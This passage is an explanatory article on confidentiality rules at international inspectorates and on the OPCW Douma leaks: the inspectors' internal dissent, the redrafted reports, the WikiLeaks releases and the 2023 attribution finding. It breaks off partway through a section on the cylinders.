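# Leaks and internal dissent in international inspection bodies

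## What are international inspectorates, and why do they work in secret?

An international inspectorate is a body whose staff check whether states, or firms within them, keep an agreement. The two best known deal with weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, was founded in 1957, and its work includes checking that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into bombs. Inspectors from both bodies visit sites, take samples, review records and report their findings, but the public sees little of this work.

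Disagreements among inspectors mostly stay hidden too. The best-known exception came in 2019, when documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. People often conflate three questions about the episode: whether the dissenting inspectors read the evidence correctly, whether the OPCW treated them fairly, and whether the leaks left the public better informed. An inspector who misread the evidence could still have been treated unfairly, and leaks could confuse the public even if the inspector was right. Answering any of these questions requires knowing how these organisations work and what their staff may say to whom.

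### Who runs an inspectorate

Governments own these bodies, pay for them and receive their reports. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, every member state has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference meets once a year, sets each member's financial contribution and appoints the Director-General. A state that falls two full years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. The Conference also elects an Executive Council of 41 states, with a quota for each region, to supervise the work between sessions. Council members serve two-year terms, and decisions on matters of substance need 28 votes, two-thirds of the full Council.

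The permanent staff make up the Technical Secretariat. The Director-General leads it for a four-year term, renewable once, and supervises the inspectors. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments agree not to influence them. The treaty describes them as officers responsible only to the Conference and the Council, and so not to the public. When inspectors investigate an alleged chemical attack under the treaty's own procedure, they must give the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a final one within 30 days. The Director-General then sends both reports to the Council and all member states, but the procedure does not include publishing them.

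The IAEA has a similar structure, with a General Conference of all members, a smaller Board of Governors, a Director General and a secretariat that includes the inspectors. According to analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, the secretariat supplies technical and legal findings, and the Board makes the political judgement of whether a state has broken its obligations. The IAEA must then report any breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board is made up of governments, some of which would prefer inspectors to reach a different conclusion, and it has no established definition of non-compliance to guide it. It reported Iraq in 1991 and Romania in 1992 as a matter of routine, but took more than two years to reach a formal finding on Iran.

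### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The treaty requires the OPCW to "take every precaution" to protect what it learns about civil and military sites. The details are in the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, which has the same legal force. Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it, and that it concerns, designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that its release could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the mechanisms for implementing the treaty. Other information is also secret by default. The OPCW may release general information if the Conference or the Council has decided on it, and any information if the state concerned expressly agrees. It may release classified material only through procedures that the Conference has approved.

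The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017), a revised version of a 1997 text, defines "information" to include documents, photographs, samples, and even the clothes an inspector wore on site. The definition also covers false or inaccurate information, so a mistaken draft can be as confidential as a correct one. The policy sorts confidential material into three classes.

| Class | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
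|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudice to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, firm or person | Routine confidential letters, internal working papers, the Secretariat's own decision-making |
| Protected | Substantial damage to the same things | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished production technology |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage to the same things, or to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, site photographs and plans, customer lists |

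Releasing a memo in which an inspector argues that a finding is wrong might hurt the credibility of the organisation's work, and papers on internal decision-making may be Restricted in any case. But the policy also requires the Director-General to weigh the benefits of spreading general information, and it bars states from using a confidential label to hide a violation. An internal document's author, however, gives it only a provisional class, and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. Even unclassified documents stay inside the organisation until someone clears them for release.

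A document's classification determines how carefully staff must handle it. Access is governed by a separate "need to know" rule, under which staff may see confidential material only if their task requires it. Each post has a written description of the access that goes with it. Staff who doubt a finding can therefore commit a breach by asking a trusted colleague on another team for a second opinion. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which resulted from an inquiry into the Douma leaks, faulted one inspector for showing his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

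Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements. Under the Annex, these last through employment and for five years afterward, but a separate paragraph forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. The 2020 inquiry report says only that the agreements remain in effect after separation. The difference hardly matters for the Douma inspectors, because the five years had not passed for either of them when the first leak occurred in May 2019. One had left in August 2018, and the other left the month of the leak.

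The Director-General is responsible for enforcement and must open an investigation when there are sufficient signs of a breach or when a member state alleges one. The Director-General then decides on the punishment, and in serious cases may waive the staff member's immunity from prosecution. The OPCW policy extends the rights and duties of inspected states to fact-finding missions, so the Syrian investigations fell under the same rules as routine inspections of chemical plants.

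### Reasons for the secrecy

Most of these confidentiality rules exist because states would not have let inspectors in without them. While diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported a widely shared view that the treaty could pose the highest risk of losing confidential information yet seen in arms control. Chemical companies supported the treaty in principle but worried about their business secrets, since an inspector at a plant may well see process diagrams or a list of customers. Governments worried about military sites. Some developing countries resisted the more intrusive inspections on security grounds, and support was growing within the US administration for a limited right to refuse inspections made on request.

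Witnesses also need protection, because they may return home to live within reach of the people they have accused. In May 2014 a bomb struck the lead vehicle of an OPCW convoy on its way to the Syrian town of Kafr Zita, and gunmen detained some of the team. Later that year the investigators interviewed 37 witnesses to chlorine attacks at a safe location outside Syria.

Outside experts face a milder form of the same risk. For Douma, the OPCW's investigators consulted three independent specialists, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. The OPCW's inquiry report gives their fields but not their names. Anonymity makes it harder for a government or a campaign to pressure them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their qualifications or asking how sure they were.

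Inspectors also depend on tips from intelligence agencies, because they do not have spy satellites. In 1991 American pictures showed unusual commotion at a site in Iraq, and the United States suggested that the IAEA inspect the site. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time, recalled in a 2016 interview with the researcher Michal Onderco that it turned out to hold calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectorates but is critical to effective verification.

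*Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, offers a theory of why states so often hold such evidence back. A state stands to gain from proving a violation ("incrimination benefits"), but publishing the proof lets others change their behaviour in ways that hurt that state ("adaptation costs"). When Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, the pictures alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy the mass graves. A state faces a "disclosure dilemma" only when both the benefit and the cost are real. Blacking out the sensitive parts does not help much, because few people are persuaded by a bare accusation from a government with a stake in the matter.

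An international organisation can solve this problem if it can keep evidence secret. The state hands over its evidence in confidence, the organisation's experts check it against other sources, and only their conclusion circulates widely. In a 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault, whereas scholars usually describe international organisations as conveyor belts that carry information to everyone. Almost half of the international organisations in their data have some process of this kind.

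To test this idea, Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) uses new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examines every known case of nuclear proliferation. It finds that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The theory predicts the first result almost directly. It is harder to say how much of the drop in suspected facilities came from better secrecy, because that effect involves a longer chain of causes and the IAEA was also overhauling its inspections after the shock of Iraq. Still, the evidence is a reason to doubt that more openness always makes an inspectorate more effective.

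Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking an inspectorate's reasoning. Carnegie and Carson accept this, noting that when details are withheld, outsiders must rely on the organisation's reputation for expert and unbiased judgement. They add that states can influence who gets investigated by choosing when to share intelligence. Greco thought in 1991 that the IAEA had succeeded in keeping secrets but illustrated the danger of confidentiality rules so strict that they hamper the openness on which confidence in a treaty depends. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) complained that specialists had been redesigning the IAEA's inspection system without explaining it to outsiders, including the agency's own member states.

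Public disagreement among inspectors does so much harm to an inspectorate because readers cannot redo the analysis in its reports. They trust a report because competent people saw the evidence and agreed on what it meant. When readers learn that one of those people disagreed, they have less reason to trust the report, but little basis for judging the dissent, since most of the dissenter's evidence is secret too.

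### Dissent, reports of wrongdoing, leaks and hacks

Internal dissent occurs when a staff member expresses disagreement with a finding or decision inside the organisation. Before the OPCW issued its interim report on Douma in July 2018, an inspector raised concerns about the draft. The OPCW says he later confirmed in writing that he agreed with the version it released. Such dissent breaks no rule as long as it stays among people with a need to know, and the treaty lets inspectors attach differing observations to an inspection report.

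Reporting wrongdoing means accusing someone of misconduct, as when an inspector tells the auditors that a supervisor destroyed a sample. Two chemists can disagree about what a sample shows without either having done anything wrong. The distinction is less clear when an inspector believes that managers suppressed evidence on purpose, which is largely why people dispute whether the word "whistleblower" fits the OPCW inspectors.

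In a leak, someone with access to confidential material releases it to people not authorised to have it. In May 2019 an engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media. The OPCW's inquiry investigated two inspectors but did not find enough evidence to say that either had sent the assessment there.

In a hack-and-leak, an outsider steals material and publishes it for effect. The files may be genuine, but the thief chooses which ones to release. The thief usually breaks into a computer, but physical theft works as well. According to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Israeli agents raided a warehouse in Iran in January 2018 and removed half a ton of files on the country's nuclear weapons work. Israel's prime minister disclosed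 the haul at a press conference that April.

### What the two Syria teams could say

Two OPCW teams with different jobs have investigated chemical attacks in Syria. The Director-General announced the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in April 2014, with the Syrian government's agreement. Its task was to establish whether someone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not to name who. This limit is specific to the FFM. Under the treaty's own procedure for investigating alleged use, OPCW inspectors must report any information they collect that might help identify where the weapons came from.

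A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations was first responsible for identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but it ended in late 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the Technical Secretariat, which led to the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The IIT can investigate an incident once the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or were likely used.

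The two teams' reports show the difference. In March 2019 the FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma, but it did not identify who was responsible. In 2024 the IIT named the Islamic State as the perpetrator of a 2015 sulfur mustard attack in the town of Marea, and linked particular people and departments within the group to the attack.

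At Douma the two jobs were hard to keep separate. The FFM needed to know how two gas cylinders had got to where the inspectors found them, because that would help establish whether there had been an attack at all. Only the Syrian government and its allies were flying aircraft over the town, so suspicion would fall on them if the cylinders had been dropped from the air, and on people on the ground if someone had carried them in by hand. An engineer who studied the dents in a cylinder was therefore working on a question within the FFM's mandate, but the answer would go a long way towards identifying a culprit, which was outside it.

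## What happened inside the OPCW before and during the Douma leaks?

That engineer was Ian Henderson, a South African who joined the OPCW as one of its first inspectors in 1997. His study of the cylinders was the first document to leak, in May 2019. The dispute had started almost a year earlier, when a chemist named Brendan Whelan protested about changes to a draft report. Both men had led inspection teams during earlier spells at the organisation.

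The two sides agree on most of the dates and on the wording of the leaked emails. They disagree about who authorised what and why managers acted as they did. Aaron Maté, a journalist at The Grayzone, argues in *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) that the OPCW covered up a staged attack. Brian Whitaker reaches nearly the opposite view in *Leaked OPCW documents*, on his blog, al-bab, as does the investigative group Bellingcat. Both sides quote many of the same emails, so a reader can usually separate the wording from each side's interpretation.

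### From the attack to the first draft

Reports of the attack began to circulate on 7 April 2018. Death tolls ranged from 40 to 70, and some reports named chlorine while others named sarin. Armed opposition groups blamed the government, which replied that the media wing of Jaysh al-Islam, the rebel group in control of Douma, had fabricated the incident. A week later, before any inspector had reached the town, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government sites. A finding that no attack had taken place would therefore have embarrassed three of the OPCW's most powerful members, while a finding that one had would have embarrassed Russia.

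The OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), an unpublished draft that later leaked, contains a chronology of the deployment. One team had assembled in Damascus by 15 April. Another left the next day for a neighbouring country (called "Country X" in OPCW documents, probably Turkey) to interview witnesses and receive samples. After a UN security party came under fire on 18 April, the Damascus team could not visit Douma until 21 April. Over the following days it visited a residential block with a cylinder on the roof terrace (Location 2), an apartment with a cylinder lying on a bed (Location 4), and the hospital where casualties had reportedly gone for treatment.

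The two teams gathered more than 100 samples and sent 31 of them for priority analysis. By 22 May they knew that the laboratories had found no nerve agent but had found chlorinated organic chemicals, a residue that chlorine can leave in wood and other materials.

Whelan travelled to Syria but never left the command post in Damascus. The OPCW says this was because he had not completed the training for field work. Maté calls him the mission's scientific coordinator. Both descriptions can be true, and writers on both sides of the dispute name him as the main author of the first draft report. In a 2026 account of his case, Whelan recalled that he and two senior colleagues also went to Germany in June 2018 to consult toxicologists about the victims' symptoms.

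### The fight over the interim report

The first draft ran to 116 pages, or 30 without its annexes. It reported that nerve agent was absent and that chlorinated chemicals not naturally found in the environment were present. It said the cylinders might have been the source of a chemical release, but that there was not enough evidence to affirm this. Some of the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine exposure. The draft considered more than one explanation for the deaths, including an incident with no chemical involved, and did not settle on any.

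A second draft followed, running to 34 pages, or 16 without annexes. Maté attributes it to unidentified officials, and Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 1* describes it as a management redraft. Both the length and the conclusion had changed. The draft now stated that the team had "sufficient evidence" that chlorine, or another reactive chemical containing chlorine, was "likely released from cylinders", and that the chlorinated chemicals were present at "high levels". It dropped the discussion of symptoms and most of the material on how the cylinders came to rest where they did.

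As al-bab points out, the final report restored much of the missing material, including the witnesses' narrative and the chemistry of the wood samples. This is a good answer to the charge that managers permanently suppressed the first draft, but a weaker one to Whelan's complaint, which was about what the OPCW was going to publish that summer. The final report still omitted a description of how gas from the rooftop cylinder could have spread down the stairwell. That description would have helped the case for an attack, so not all the cuts favoured that case.

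On 22 June 2018 Whelan wrote to Robert Fairweather, the Chief of Cabinet and so the Director-General's closest aide. The text, which Closer Look On Syria's *Leaked OPCW email* reproduces, contains several distinct complaints:

- The evidence showed only that some samples had touched a chemical containing reactive chlorine. Household bleach was one candidate, and to single out chlorine gas was "disingenuous".
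- The levels were mostly in parts per billion, some as low as one or two, so the word "high" probably overstated them.
- The redraft left out the mismatch between the symptoms and chlorine, which three toxicologists had also noted.
- It left out the comparison between the damage to the cylinders and the damage to the roofs, which helped to distinguish the presence of a toxic chemical from its use as a weapon.

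He asked the OPCW to release the original in full. If it released the shorter draft instead, he wanted to attach his differing observations, and he cited the treaty's Verification Annex in support.

Maté first published Fairweather's answer in late 2020. In it, Fairweather denied that the Director-General's office had ordered the cuts. He wrote that the office had only asked that the report "did not speculate", and he reminded Whelan that this was an interim report. He told Whelan to sit down with the team leader and the rest of the team. A one-line notice followed, in which Fairweather asked to recall a message with the same subject line as Whelan's complaint. Maté takes this as an attempt to erase the complaint from the OPCW's servers. But the wording matches the notice that Microsoft Outlook automatically sends when people recall their own messages, so Fairweather may have been recalling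 his reply. He did not answer Maté's questions about it.

The protest worked at least in part, and the OPCW did not publish the second draft. Whelan had asked to attach differing observations only if that draft came out, so his request lapsed. The team spent early July negotiating a third text. On 4 July one member proposed a sentence about the cylinders' "possible trajectories". Another objected that this implied the cylinders had flown through the air, which the team was not yet concluding, and the team leader, Sami Barrek, accepted the point.

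Barrek was less accommodating about the chemistry. Four members, reportedly including Henderson, had persuaded him to state that the chlorinated chemicals were present only at trace levels. On the morning of 5 July he told the team he had removed the statement. One colleague warned that readers would now jump to a simplistic conclusion. Another asked whether he was overruling the team's recommendation on his own. Barrek replied that most of the team supported him and that he could take unilateral decisions anyway. A third colleague suggested a compromise and called the matter "a political wordsmithing situation, not purely technical". Barrek had deleted a fact that several of his experts thought readers needed, though al-bab fairly describes the tone of the exchange as mostly calm and constructive.

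The inspectors say that on the same day, Fairweather called members of the team to a meeting with three visiting American officials, who pressed them to conclude that the Syrian government had carried out a gas attack. Henderson later confirmed that he had been at the meeting. The main source for what the Americans said is an inspector known by the pseudonym "Alex", who spoke to journalists in 2019.

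The OPCW published the interim report on 6 July 2018. It was 26 pages long, or 11 without the annexes, and dealt mostly with how the mission was carried out. In it, the OPCW reported finding no nerve agent but "various chlorinated organic chemicals", gave no levels, and left the conclusions for later. The OPCW says that Whelan confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed to this version. Maté calls it a compromise that dropped the worst edits but still left out important findings. The two accounts are compatible, because Whelan could accept a thin progress report without accepting a conclusion that other people reached eight months later.

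By then Whelan was losing his place in the investigation. According to Maté, managers told him on 2 July to hand over all the Douma data to a new "core team", which would write the final report. Its only member who had entered Douma was a paramedic. From then on, Whelan considered himself a member of the investigation team in name only. The OPCW has given two accounts of when he left that team. The Director-General wrote to him that he remained part of it until he finished handing over confidential material by 3 August, but the OPCW later told an employment tribunal that he had completed his handover on 12 July. His contract ended around the end of August.

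The OPCW stresses that the FFM did most of its analysis after Whelan had left. Maté counters that 70 per cent of the chemical analyses and 90 per cent of the interview assessments were complete before the interim report. But those figures measure the volume of work, and the later work covered questions that both drafts had left unresolved. The FFM consulted toxicologists again in September and October 2018, and late that year it hired experts to study the cylinders.

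### Henderson's study of the cylinders

Henderson was on a routine posting at the Damascus command post when the FFM was working in Douma, and he joined some of its visits. Back in The Hague, he considered himself "clearly the most qualified team member" to assess the cylinders, but the FFM announced in its interim report that it would consult suitable outside experts.

In an email chain of 30 July 2018, Henderson proposed a change to the minutes of an internal meeting at which staff had discussed further work on the cylinders. Barrek replied that anyone not on the FFM's list of members "should not be involved in this matter". Whitaker's *Denying the Obvious*, an al-bab book about the Syrian chemical attacks, treats this as a sign that colleagues saw Henderson as a loose cannon.

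The two sides give different accounts of what he did next. The OPCW inquiry into the leaks found that he had contacted companies about an engineering study that July without authorisation, and that the FFM's leader told him to stop approaching outside parties. From August he worked with university professors anyway. The inquiry also found that in September he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know he had been told to stop, and that he told the official the university would receive only public material.

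Henderson set out his version in a written statement to members of the UN Security Council in January 2020, which Maté obtained. He said he had told several top officials about the study, starting in late summer 2018. By his account, Sebastien Braha, who succeeded Fairweather as Chief of Cabinet, replied, "I don't see why both studies can't be done." Henderson took this as permission. He had also written in an earlier memo that the OPCW's Director of Inspectorate had approved the work.

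So both sides accept that someone senior approved something. They disagree about whether that person knew the relevant facts, and whether approval from one part of the organisation could override an instruction from the FFM's leader. Whitaker, who has little sympathy for Henderson's conclusions, doubts that Henderson could have finished the study without internal support. In al-bab's *The Douma chemical weapons investigation and the role of Ian Henderson*, Whitaker says he understands that the OPCW paid two universities for their help. He also notes that nobody seems to have explicitly told Henderson to drop the study itself.

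The FFM's three outside experts, working separately and from three different countries, reported in December 2018 that falling cylinders could have caused the damage at both locations. Henderson received his own results only in late January 2019. In a 15-page summary he argued for "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed", which would mean that someone had staged the scene. He showed the summary to colleagues for comment before he tried to submit it. He called this peer review, but the OPCW inquiry counted it as a breach. The OPCW also says that he never saw all the witness interviews and laboratory results, or the experts' assessments.

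### Did Henderson belong to the Fact-Finding Mission?

When the study leaked, the OPCW's press office said that Henderson had never been a member of the FFM. His status determines whether the OPCW had declined an unsolicited paper from a staff member or left out the findings of the team's own engineer.

Henderson bases his case on the work he did. He says he deployed to Douma five times as part of the FFM, three of them as leader of a sub-team. He took samples at the hospital, measured one of the two sites, and inspected and sealed the cylinders. By his own account, he also wrote two sections for the first draft of the interim report. In an email of 20 May 2019 that Bellingcat attributes to "Alex", the writer told the OPCW's Director of Strategy and Policy that the denial was "patently untrue" and that Henderson was the only engineer on the team.

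The OPCW describes Henderson's role as minor and supporting. It says that his name does not appear in the mandates for FFM deployments and that staff at the command post customarily help. However, it accepts most of his list of activities and adds that he was later assigned to inventory the information on the cylinders and work out what further studies would need. Henderson remembered this as being "assigned the task of analysis and assessment" of the cylinders' ballistics, but in another email he described it more modestly as contributing to a review.

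Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) cites an internal email of February 2019 in which Braha refers to Henderson as "someone who was not part of the FFM". Braha did not expect outsiders to read it and had no reason to pretend, so it is good evidence that managers did not invent the distinction after the leak. It does not prove that colleagues in Douma would have recognised the distinction. On the evidence, Henderson did a good deal of the FFM's work without formally belonging to it, so the press office's flat denial was misleading about his role, although it was accurate about his status.

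### The document registry

Henderson says he began trying to deliver his study on 15 February 2019. The earliest attempt Bellingcat could find in the leaked emails dates from 27 February. He says Barrek refused to take it, "stating that he had been instructed not to accept it". The final report was almost ready, and the OPCW was sharing the draft with only a very small group, partly because Russian intelligence officers had tried to hack its wifi in April 2018. Henderson, who was not in that group, complained that people who had worked at the sites, himself included, did not know whether they would get to read the report before it came out.

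Managers eventually decided that he should give the study to Braha. When their message reached him on 28 February, he had already left a copy at the OPCW's secure registry, Documents Registration and Archiving, at 2:45 that afternoon. He was going to be away for the next two days and emailed to say it was there for collection.

Braha wrote back that he wanted to see Henderson about "the situation, not the document". He ordered the study removed from the registry, saying its staff had instructions not to deal with non-routine missions. He added a line that later made headlines: "And please remove all traces, if any, of its delivery/storage/whatever in DRA." In a second email that afternoon, he asked on whose authority Henderson had done the work outside the FFM and its secure network.

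WikiLeaks and Maté see the order as part of a cover-up, an attempt to get rid of an unwelcome study the day before the OPCW published the opposite conclusion. Bellingcat and al-bab see it as routine records management, since a paper on a highly confidential investigation had been stored somewhere not meant for such papers. They can point to Braha's explanation in the same email, and to the fact that the FFM kept a copy and the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team accepted another in March.

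The housekeeping explanation accounts well for the order to take the document out, but less well for the order to remove traces of its delivery, because an archive can pass on a misfiled paper and still record that it came in. Braha's question about authority is also hard to square with his earlier remark that both studies could go ahead, if Henderson remembered that remark correctly. Braha may have meant something narrower, or Henderson may have read too much into it. Braha at least wanted no record in the registry that the study had arrived, but the emails do not show that he wanted to destroy the study.

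The OPCW published the final report the next day, 1 March 2019, without mentioning Henderson's conclusions. The FFM relied on its three experts and called the cylinders a "possible" source of the chlorine, a more cautious word than the "likely" Whelan had objected to. It also dropped the word "high" and adopted Whelan's wording for chemicals "containing reactive chlorine". These three changes matched what Whelan had argued for, but he rejected the report as a whole.

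### From private letters to a public leak

Both men first took their objections to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, who had started the job in July 2018, after the interim report. On 12 March 2019 Henderson briefed the Investigation and Identification Team, which in 2023 blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. Two days later he wrote to Arias that about 20 inspectors had expressed concern, and that the final report did not reflect the views of everyone who had deployed to Douma. The OPCW had first mobilised nine inspectors for the mission, so his figure presumably includes colleagues who had not worked on the case. He complained that all but one of the people who wrote the report had worked only in Country X. He offered to apologise if experts found him wrong.

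Henderson told the Security Council members that he had also asked for a technical meeting with the report's authors and the three outside experts, and had not got one. He met at least six senior officials. A manager warned him of "consequences" if he tried to reach Arias directly, and the internal oversight office rejected the file of concerns he submitted. Several people sympathised, he said, but told him it was too late, or that his complaint would "play into the Russian narrative". These conversations are known only from his statement. In emails to Whelan that Maté published, an unnamed OPCW director expressed the same worry about Russia, which makes Henderson's account more believable.

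Whelan wrote to Arias on 25 March 2019, mainly to say that the final report left out the German toxicologists' opinion and how low the levels of chlorinated chemicals had been. When he got no answer, he asked the same director to arrange a meeting and offered to fly to The Hague. Officials told him to write again, which he did on 25 April. Arias replied on 7 June that he had confidence in the report, and reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement. Later that summer Whelan tried to reach him through two colleagues who had been on the trip to Germany. The Chief of Cabinet told them the Director-General's instructions were to "not engage with this person".

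Meanwhile the study had leaked. Arias disclosed in the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019) that he had received the first sign of the leak in March, and in April Russia sent the OPCW a critique with some sentences strikingly similar to the study's. The copy that became public arrived by post, in a plain white envelope, at the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics who were already attacking the final report. They had argued in their *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* that a duty to expose a cover-up would override OPCW secrecy agreements in most countries. They put the study on their website on 13 May 2019. Two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was about to expire, and had him escorted from the building.

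The sender remains unknown, since the OPCW's inquiry found insufficient evidence that it was Henderson or Whelan. Henderson told officials that the publication surprised him, but that he was glad people could finally read his findings.

On 28 May 2019 Arias explained to member states why the final report had not mentioned the study. al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* reproduces his statement. He said the study "pointed at possible attribution" and therefore fell outside the FFM's mandate, so he had sent it to the team responsible for naming culprits. He added that the FFM had examined and weighed the information in it. That can hardly be true of the study itself, which reached the registry on the afternoon before publication, but it may well be true of the underlying measurements and photographs. In February 2020 the OPCW shifted its emphasis and called the study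 a personal document that Henderson had produced without authorisation and from incomplete information. Maté presents this as a change of story. The two reasons are compatible, but the May statement omitted the second, when the question was most pressing.

### The Brussels panel and WikiLeaks

In October 2019 "Alex" presented his case at a closed meeting in Brussels. The Courage Foundation, which has close links to WikiLeaks, organised the meeting and invited the panel. al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) identifies Alex as Whelan. Early press accounts said Alex was responsible for collecting samples at the scene, which conflicts with Whelan having stayed in Damascus. But Whelan was in charge of sampling questions, and reporters may have confused that with collecting the samples himself.

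The panel included José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, and was unanimous. Its members wrote in the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) that they had little doubt the FFM's conclusions on chemistry, toxicology, ballistics and witness testimony were all flawed. They had seen evidence that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 thought the symptoms inconsistent with chlorine, and they asked why the OPCW had never mentioned it. They also admitted that they lacked the technical competence to choose between Henderson's study and the official one, which is a large concession given that they had called the official ballistics flawed. Whitaker complains that the organisers picked people who would be sympathetic. For more than a month, outsiders could not test the panel's judgement because none of Alex's documents had been published.

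WikiLeaks then published ten of them over five weeks.

| Released in 2019 | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November | Whelan's email to Fairweather, 22 June 2018 | Objections to the second draft; request to publish the original or attach differing observations |
| 14 December | First draft of the interim report, June 2018 | 116 pages, with open questions about the symptoms and the cylinders |
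| 14 December | Second draft, June 2018 | 34 pages, with chlorine "likely released from cylinders" |
| 14 December | FFM emails, July 2018 | Argument over trace levels and Barrek's decision to leave them out |
| 14 December | Henderson's memo to Arias, 14 March 2019 | Concerns of "about 20 inspectors"; complaint that the core team had excluded people who went to Douma |
| 14 December | Email to the Director of Strategy and Policy, 20 May 2019 | Defence of Henderson as a member of the FFM |
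| 27 December | Emails, July 2018 | Barrek's instruction that people not on the team list stay out of the Douma work |
| 27 December | Minutes of the June 2018 meeting with toxicologists | Experts' view that the symptoms did not match chlorine |
| 27 December | Emails about those minutes, August 2018 | A participant's objections to the way a colleague had written them |
| 27 December | Emails, 26–28 February 2019 | Henderson's attempts to deliver his study; Braha's order to the registry |

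After the first release, Arias told the OPCW's annual conference that individuals in any thorough inquiry will express "subjective views". He stood by the FFM's conclusion.

The documents support much of what Whelan had been saying. Someone did rewrite his draft to make the case for chlorine look stronger, and the toxicologists' opinion did exist. The documents also undermine some claims that had circulated in the meantime. According to press reports, Alex had said that the first draft described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". The draft gave this as only one possibility and stated that no conclusion could yet be reached. World Socialist Web Site (2019), reporting on the last release a day later, wrongly called Braha the head of the OPCW, which made his order to the registry seem weightier than it was.

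The toxicology papers are the hardest to use. Staff wrote the minutes on 20 August 2018, two and a half months after the meeting. According to the minutes, the experts were "conclusive" that the symptoms did not correlate with exposure to chlorine, and they also raised the possibility of a staged attack. One OPCW participant, whose email al-bab's *Douma investigation* quotes, found that summary misleading. He wrote that the experts' insight was limited because the OPCW had given them only public videos and photographs, and he took the talk of staging as ordinary scientific scepticism. But he too thought the circumstances of the deaths did not match chlorine.

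The ten documents also do not cover the whole investigation. Bellingcat noticed that WikiLeaks had released no internal FFM emails from after 30 August 2018. Over the following six months, the core team consulted more toxicologists, received the three engineering studies and wrote the final report. Whelan had left by then and Henderson was outside the team. Bellingcat suspects that WikiLeaks either had no emails from those months or held back ones that did not help its case.

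## Were the dissenting inspectors right about Douma?

The two inspectors made different claims. Henderson's study pointed to a staged attack. Whelan's narrower protest, in June 2018, concerned what the evidence could then support and what the redraft had left out. Whelan could therefore be right about the draft even if a helicopter did drop the cylinders.

A helicopter very probably dropped the chlorine cylinders at Douma. Evidence that the OPCW published after the leaks strongly supports this, and Henderson's contrary conclusion depended on an assumption about altitude that he apparently never justified. The dissenters had a stronger case about what the OPCW had overstated or left out, and one medical question they raised still has no full answer.

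### The 2023 investigation

Most of the later evidence comes from the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The OPCW (2023) published the team's report on Douma in January 2023, after two years of work. The team had reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and had consulted ten outside experts. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders on the evening of 7 April 2018. The cylinder on the roof terrace at Location 2 released chlorine that killed 43 people, all of whom the team could name. The other cylinder lay on a bed at Location 4. That building was empty at the time, but the gas mildly affected people who arrived later.

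"Reasonable grounds" means that enough reliable information supports the finding. International commissions of inquiry use the same standard, which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs to convict.

Syria did not let the IIT visit the sites, and the team could not examine the cylinders either. Syria had told the OPCW in 2018 that it was storing them in a secure location, but in July 2021 it reported that an airstrike had destroyed them. The IIT's experts therefore worked mainly from samples, measurements and photographs, whereas Henderson had inspected the cylinders in person.

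The IIT also belongs to the Secretariat whose earlier report was being criticised, and it took the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion as its starting point. A sceptic could reasonably have preferred a review by outsiders. Still, the team gave the main technical questions to specialists who had never worked on Douma, and one of its four scenarios was that no chemical attack had taken place. It asked Syria and Russia for evidence of staging. Syria did not reply, and Russia answered that the team had no lawful mandate. The IIT's head, Santiago Oñate (2023), said his team drew no inference from Syria's silence in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*.

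### The cylinders

At Location 2, the cylinder lay on the terrace with its front end in a hole measuring 66 by 50 centimetres, but it had not gone through. At Location 4, the hole in the roof was much larger, 166 by 105 centimetres, and the cylinder was on a bed that was not under the hole. Its valve was largely intact. Both cylinders had come with a steel cradle fitted with fins and wheels, and the IIT's experts estimated that a full cylinder and cradle weighed nearly 300 kilograms.

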